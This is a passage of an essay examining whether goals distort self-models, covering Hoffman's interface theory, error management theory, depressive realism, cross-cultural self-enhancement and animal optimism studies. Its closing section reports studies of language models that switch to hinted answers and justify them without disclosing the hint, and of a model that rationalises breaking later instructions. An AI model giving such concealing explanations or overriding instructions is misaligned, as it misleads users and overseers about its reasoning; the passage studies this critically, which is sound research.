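|---|---|
| Incomplete | He can carry four plates, but he has no idea how many he could carry with a sprained wrist |
| Biased | He always puts his limit too low, at three |
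| Biased in his own favour | He always puts his limit too high, at six |

The premises give no reason for errors to lean one way, so at most they could show that a self-model is incomplete. To show that it is biased, someone would have to explain why the errors lean, and to show that it is biased in the system's favour, why they lean towards what the system wants. (Even a limit of three plates could be wishful thinking if the waiter would like less work.)

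### Testing the premises

A system can't represent everything, and its goals affect what it keeps. Telic states, which group experiences by how good they are for a goal, are a pure case of this. But people also represent many things that serve none of their goals. The waiter, for example, may know every word of an advertising jingle he hates. If someone insists that the jingle must serve some hidden goal, it is hard to see what could count against the premise.

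The claim that selective representations are inaccurate is less convincing. Crippen (2026), in *Errors or Adaptations?*, points out that a subway map helps people get around without depicting the city precisely. A passenger who uses one to see where to change trains makes no mistake. Like the climber who knew she could reach the summit, she would go wrong only if she relied on the map for something it leaves out, such as how far apart the stations are.

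The remaining premise holds only if systems with goals represent themselves. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in a minimal sense, because it turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. It registers the room's temperature but nothing about itself, so it has no self-model to distort. One could reply that the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. The thermostat would then not be a counterexample, but this wouldn't show that everything with goals of its own has a self-model.

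Other systems have a simple self-model and keep their goals out of it. A car's route planner can store the destination separately from its map and from its estimate of how far the car can go on the fuel in the tank. If the driver enters a town 350 miles away, an estimated range of 300 miles doesn't change. Levine's repair separates goals from beliefs in a probabilistic model by holding an agent's beliefs about the world fixed while it plans. These examples refute the claim that every goal-directed system distorts its self-model, but they don't show that human minds keep goals and beliefs as separate.

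Feedback also works against the argument, because a system that is wrong about its own abilities tends to fail. If the waiter believes he can carry six plates, he will try it and break some. But if he believes his limit is three, he will carry three safely every evening and never find out that he could manage four. Feedback therefore corrects overestimates faster than underestimates, and someone who relied on it alone might well end up underestimating his abilities.

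Few abilities give feedback as clear as carrying plates does. The waiter may also believe he is charming, but customers who find him tiresome are more likely to eat elsewhere next time than to tell him. Even regular feedback may not be enough, since the store managers who received their rankings every quarter still tended to remember them as better than they were. So people's self-models are probably most accurate where mistakes have quick and obvious consequences.

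### Does natural selection favour false perceptions?

A more radical argument for inaccuracy starts from evolution. Natural selection favors animals that survive and reproduce, whether or not they see the world as it is. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has long argued that the perceptions that help animals do this differ from accurate ones. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which he co-wrote with Prakash, Stephens and others, offers a theorem to support this claim.

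Their main example has three foods and two sensations, and it works out neatly with 28 fruits. Suppose an animal can only smell the fruits, and has to choose between one that smells sweet and one that smells sour:

| Fruit | Value to the animal | Number that smell sweet | Number that smell sour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figs | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Plums | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Berries | 3 | 3 | 9 |

An animal that follows the "Truth" strategy assumes each smell comes from its most likely source. It takes the sweet fruit to be a plum and the sour one to be a berry, so it picks the sweet fruit, which is worth 5 on average. An animal that follows the "Fitness-only" strategy calculates the average value of everything that could produce each smell. Sour fruits are worth 6.6 on average, because three of the 15 are figs, so it picks the sour one. Over many generations, "Fitness-only" animals would drive "Truth" animals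 to extinction.

Prakash and colleagues then consider all possible payoffs and probabilities. They conclude that the Fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the Truth strategy with a probability of at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of different percepts the animal can have. With 5 percepts this is 50 per cent, and with 21 it is 90 per cent.

The figure depends on some generous assumptions. The calculation allows almost any payoffs, including ones that change abruptly from one state of the world to the next. It also treats the options the two strategies rank highest as unrelated, although both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities and should often agree.

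A more basic problem is that the Truth strategy discards everything except its best guess, so it ignores the one in five chance that a sour fruit is a fig. The Fitness-only animal wins because it takes account of that chance, which requires accurate odds. If it believed that no sweet fruit could be a plum, its averages would be wrong. The example shows that acting on a single best guess can be harmful, but not that false beliefs are useful.

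Prakash and colleagues would say that this takes their set-up too literally. They let both strategies make inferences about the real world so that they could compete on equal terms, but they doubt that perception involves such inferences. Their interface theory holds that what people see is more like the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the computer without resembling anything inside it.

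### One goal or many

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, reply that the models behind the interface theory give creatures only one goal. They imagine a frog whose eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. If the frog only laid eggs, it could see both kinds of bad pool as the same colour and lose nothing. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it needs to tell fresh pools from very salty ones, although both would kill its eggs.

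To test the idea, they simulated creatures that saw 11 different amounts of a resource as either red or green. Each creature made 100 choices, and those that chose better had more offspring, which inherited their way of seeing with occasional mutations. The researchers counted perception as veridical, or accurate, if one colour covered the smaller amounts and the other the larger ones. They ran 1,000 simulations, each lasting 1,500 generations, for each number of tasks:

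| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Hoffman's result reappears when creatures have a single task but reverses when they have many. A creature could count as "accurate" here even if it saw only the difference between a little and a lot. The reversal requires that creatures see things the same way whatever they are doing, and Berke and colleagues accept that psychologists disagree about whether human perception works like this. If human perception adjusted completely to each new goal, every goal could have its own misleading picture.

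Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* supports Berke's side with a proof. If an animal has to use one fixed way of perceiving for all its tasks, and it has enough different percepts available, selection favours keeping every distinction that makes a difference to some task. The animal can merge the rest without doing worse at any task. Hoffman's result is the special case where there is only one task. Dalla Riva's simulations also suggest that the number of tasks matters less than how strongly they depend on different things. If two kinds of pool were almost equally useful for each of a thousand tasks, a frog would face little selection pressure to tell them apart.

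The case for many goals seems even stronger for a self-model. Dalla Riva cites an argument by Barton Anderson about animals that need to keep their bodies within healthy limits. If a woman could feel that her temperature was bad for her, but not whether she was hot or cold, she wouldn't know whether to put on a coat or take one off. The waiter uses the same sense of his own strength when he carries plates, decides whether to work a double shift and offers to help a friend move a piano.

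Even if Hoffman is right, his argument doesn't establish the kind of error that wishful thinking involves. The frog that sees all bad pools alike can't tell them apart, but it isn't optimistic about the water, because it still sees them as bad.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Other evolutionary arguments do predict errors that lean in one direction. A 2019 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports describes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as being only 20 feet away. The animal flees sooner, so the error helps it survive. The same discussion mentions Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which systematic errors in how people see spatial properties make them better at telling things apart.

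In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than another, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful one. One of their examples is that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. A man who wrongly thinks a woman is interested risks an embarrassing rejection, but one who wrongly thinks she isn't may miss a chance to have children. The overestimate is partly an error about the man himself, because it concerns how attractive he is.

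Suppose that a rejection would cost a man 1 point and a missed chance 9. He should ask a woman out if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will say yes, because at 10 per cent the expected costs are equal (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). If the chance is really 20 per cent, he can reach the right decision in two ways:

| | What he believes | His rule | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, bold rule | 20% chance | Ask if it is above 10% | Asks |
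| Inflated belief, ordinary rule | 60% chance | Ask if it is above 50% | Asks |

Selection acts on behaviour, so it doesn't favour an inflated belief if a person uses that belief only to decide how to act. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this point in 2010 when they distinguished biased behaviour from biased belief. The same reply applies to Johnson and Fowler's overconfident rivals and to Peacocke's animal, which could see the predator at 30 feet and run anyway.

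The inflated belief could also make his other decisions worse. If he is 60 per cent sure the woman will say yes, he might turn down a friend's invitation for Saturday night.

Haselton and Buss found that men rated women's sexual interest higher than women did. But a rating doesn't show whether a man expects a woman to say yes or has a low threshold for calling something interest. It also isn't obvious whose ratings are correct. A better test would have men bet on what particular women would do, with payments that reward accuracy.

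Crippen raises a different difficulty. People who have survived violence or other trauma often expect dangers that don't materialise, but this may be because the expectation led them to take precautions. It isn't necessarily the sign of distorted expectations that some theorists take it to be. Suppose a woman who was once attacked in an alley now takes the long way home every night. If she goes ten years without another attack, that doesn't show she was wrong about what would have happened in the alley.

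They don't show that she was right either. If she puts the risk at one in two each night and the true risk is one in a thousand, she is badly mistaken, even if her route is sensible. Crippen's argument shows that an investigator can't measure her error by counting attacks that didn't happen. Measuring it would take evidence about what happens to people who use the alley.

### Holding on to a low opinion of oneself

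Goals may not always bias self-models in a flattering direction. The social psychologist William Swann argued that many people look for bad news about themselves because they want others to see them as they see themselves. When Brian Giesler, Robert Josephs and Swann let people choose between favourable and unfavourable feedback in a 1996 study, 25 per cent of people with high self-esteem chose the unfavourable feedback, compared with 64 per cent of those with low self-esteem and 82 per cent of those with clinical depression.

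In Swann's explanation, people want to be able to predict how others will treat them, not to be inadequate. A woman who thinks she is dull may find it unsettling when someone calls her fascinating, because she no longer knows what to expect from other people. If this leads her to avoid compliments she deserves, that goal has distorted her self-model without making it more flattering.

She might also choose the unfavourable feedback because she wants the truth. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that she is dull, and thinks an assessor is equally likely to be perceptive, and right 90 per cent of the time, or guessing, and right half the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance that he is perceptive is 62 per cent if he calls her dull and 26 per cent if he calls her interesting. She therefore has good reason to read the unflattering report, given what she already believes. The study measured which feedback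 people wanted, not what they were like, so it can't show that their low opinions were wrong.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. When the button did nothing, mildly depressed students tended to notice, while the others thought they had some control. Psychologists came to call this depressive realism, and many took it to mean that people without depression protect their well-being by overestimating their control.

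Psychologists measure control in these experiments as

ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

which is the difference that pressing makes to the chance of the light coming on. If the light comes on 75 per cent of the time whether or not anyone presses, ΔP is zero. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* describes how people nevertheless tend to report some control when the light comes on often, and less when it comes on rarely.

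Wanting to feel powerful could explain this, but so could the way people sample the evidence. *Illusions of causality*, a 2015 review, suggests that depressed people are more passive and so press the button less often. Suppose two people each have 40 rounds with a light that comes on three times out of four, whatever they do:

| | Rounds in which they press | Light after a press | Light without a press |
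|---|---|---|---|
| Active person | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Passive person | 8 | 6 | 24 |

Neither person controls the light, but the active one has seen it follow a press 24 times, and she will feel more powerful if she mainly notices those coincidences. On this explanation, pressing a lot and paying too little attention to what happens when she doesn't press are enough to produce the feeling, even if she has no wish to feel in control.

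Some evidence also suggests that depressed people are pessimistic rather than realistic. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports that psychiatric patients with major depression underestimated their control when they had some. They were less likely than other people to imagine control they didn't have, but largely because they thought the good outcome had come up less often. Pessimism can produce correct answers in that situation, since someone who always says they have no control will be right when they have none.

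Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested depressive realism in a preregistered study, *Sadder ≠ Wiser*. They recruited 246 online workers and 134 students, and measured their symptoms of depression with questionnaires. Each person had 40 rounds with a button and a light. In two groups the button did nothing, and the light came on a quarter of the time in one and three-quarters of the time in the other. The remaining participants had some control over the light.

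People with more symptoms of depression were no more realistic than others, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, perhaps because of anxiety, while depression made little difference among students. Depression also made no difference to how well people estimated their intelligence test scores.

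Alloy disputes that this was a direct replication. In *Sadder but wiser?*, an article carried by Jordan News, she said the researchers had repeated only the second of her four experiments, which had the weakest results. She said they had measured people's depression in advance, so moods might have changed by the day of the test, and had asked for judgements throughout the task instead of only at the end. She also said the people who weren't depressed hadn't shown the usual illusion of control, which made the results hard to interpret.

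That last objection has some force, because an experiment can't show whether depression removes an illusion if none of the participants had it. But the absence of the illusion is hard to reconcile with the view that healthy minds generally need it. Asking people to keep track of what happened may have been enough to remove it.

A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found a tiny depressive realism effect overall, so the 1979 result was probably not pure chance. Depressed people's judgements were also too positive on average, by 0.14 standard deviations, against 0.29 for other people. The difference was larger in studies without an objective standard for comparison. In *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, Bortolotti and Antrobus reviewed the related idea that judging oneself accurately harms mental health, and also found reasons for caution.

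### People in other cultures

Most of the experiments on flattering self-images took place in North America and Europe. In 2007, Steven Heine and Takeshi Hamamura combined 91 comparisons between Westerners and East Asians. Westerners showed a self-flattering bias of 0.87 standard deviations, East Asians showed none (−0.01), and Asian Americans were in between, at 0.52.

East Asians might privately think as well of themselves as anyone else but be more modest in what they tell researchers. Indirect tests of self-esteem found no difference between the groups, which fits this explanation, but psychologists disagree about what those tests measure. A 2001 study by Heine and colleagues found behaviour that modesty in front of a researcher wouldn't explain. They gave people false feedback on a task and then left them alone with a similar one. North Americans kept at it longer if they thought they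 had done well the first time, and Japanese students if they thought they had done badly.

Constantine Sedikides and colleagues argue that people everywhere overrate themselves on the traits their culture values. An American may overrate her originality, for example, and a Japanese woman her loyalty. If so, averaging over many traits could hide a bias in each culture. However, much of their evidence is that people rate themselves above average, which doesn't prove bias on its own, as with the drivers who had never had an accident.

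East Asians' self-ratings could have an average bias of zero even if none of them saw themselves accurately, since half could overrate themselves and half underrate themselves by the same amount. But that average is hard to reconcile with the idea that having goals is enough to make a person's self-image too flattering, because people in Japan have as many goals as people in the United States.

### Pessimistic rats

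Researchers can test how animals respond to ambiguous signals, though they can't ask animals what they think of themselves. In 2004, Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl trained rats to press a lever for food after one tone, and to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise by not pressing it after another. They then played tones in between the two. Rats living in unpredictable conditions were slower and less likely to press the lever after tones close to the food tone.

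In 2020, Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues combined 71 similar studies of 22 species and found that animals in better conditions responded more optimistically, though the overall effect was small. So motivational states seem to influence judgements even in animals far removed from humans. But the pessimistic rats presumably wanted food as much as the others did and behaved as if it was less likely, so they were not engaging in wishful thinking.

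The stressed rats may not even have thought food less likely. If food is as good as the noise is bad, a rat should press whenever the chance of food is above 50 per cent. If stress makes the noise twice as unpleasant, it should press only above 67 per cent. A stressed rat and an unstressed rat that both put the chance at 60 per cent would then behave differently, even though they agree about the tone. As with the man deciding whether to ask someone out, a cautious rule can produce the same behaviour as a pessimistic belief. The rats were also judging tones rather than themselves.

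### Language models that follow a hint

Some recent studies of language models use the term "motivated reasoning", a term that suggests goals bias these systems too. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, a label marking one option as correct, or an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have chosen one option. The models often switched to the hinted answer and argued for it without mentioning the hint.

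The supposed earlier reply changed the most answers, and the label changed the fewest. Models were more likely to switch on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where they often kept their original answer. People similarly find it easier to justify a convenient conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous.

But Mirtaheri and Belkin count a response as motivated whenever the model gives the hinted answer and gave a different one without the hint. That definition doesn't require a goal, or even a mistake. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is A and a 40 per cent chance that it is B. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time then tells her that it is B. She should now be 73 per cent sure of B and switch her answer. If she explains her answer without mentioning the expert, her explanation is misleading, but the shoppers who praised identical stockings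 gave similarly misleading explanations without any motive.

Researchers could test whether a goal is involved by varying the goal and keeping the information the same. They might train copies of a model to agree with users to different degrees, then tell each copy that a coin toss had picked option B. A coin toss is no evidence for B, so if the copies trained to agree more switched to B more often, their learned goal would be the likely cause. Howe and Carroll (2025) come closer to such a test in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, where they found that training a small model for one aim led it to rationalise breaking later instructions that conflicted with that aim.

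In 2025, Casey Barkan and colleagues measured whether language models are right about their own abilities, which neither of the previous two studies did. They asked models to predict whether they would succeed at particular tasks. Every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would get right. The error is flattering, but the models might simply have picked up confident ways of talking from their training text. One way to check would be to have a model predict how another model would do on the same tasks. If it overrated the other model just as much, a goal of succeeding would be an unlikely explanation for its overconfidence.
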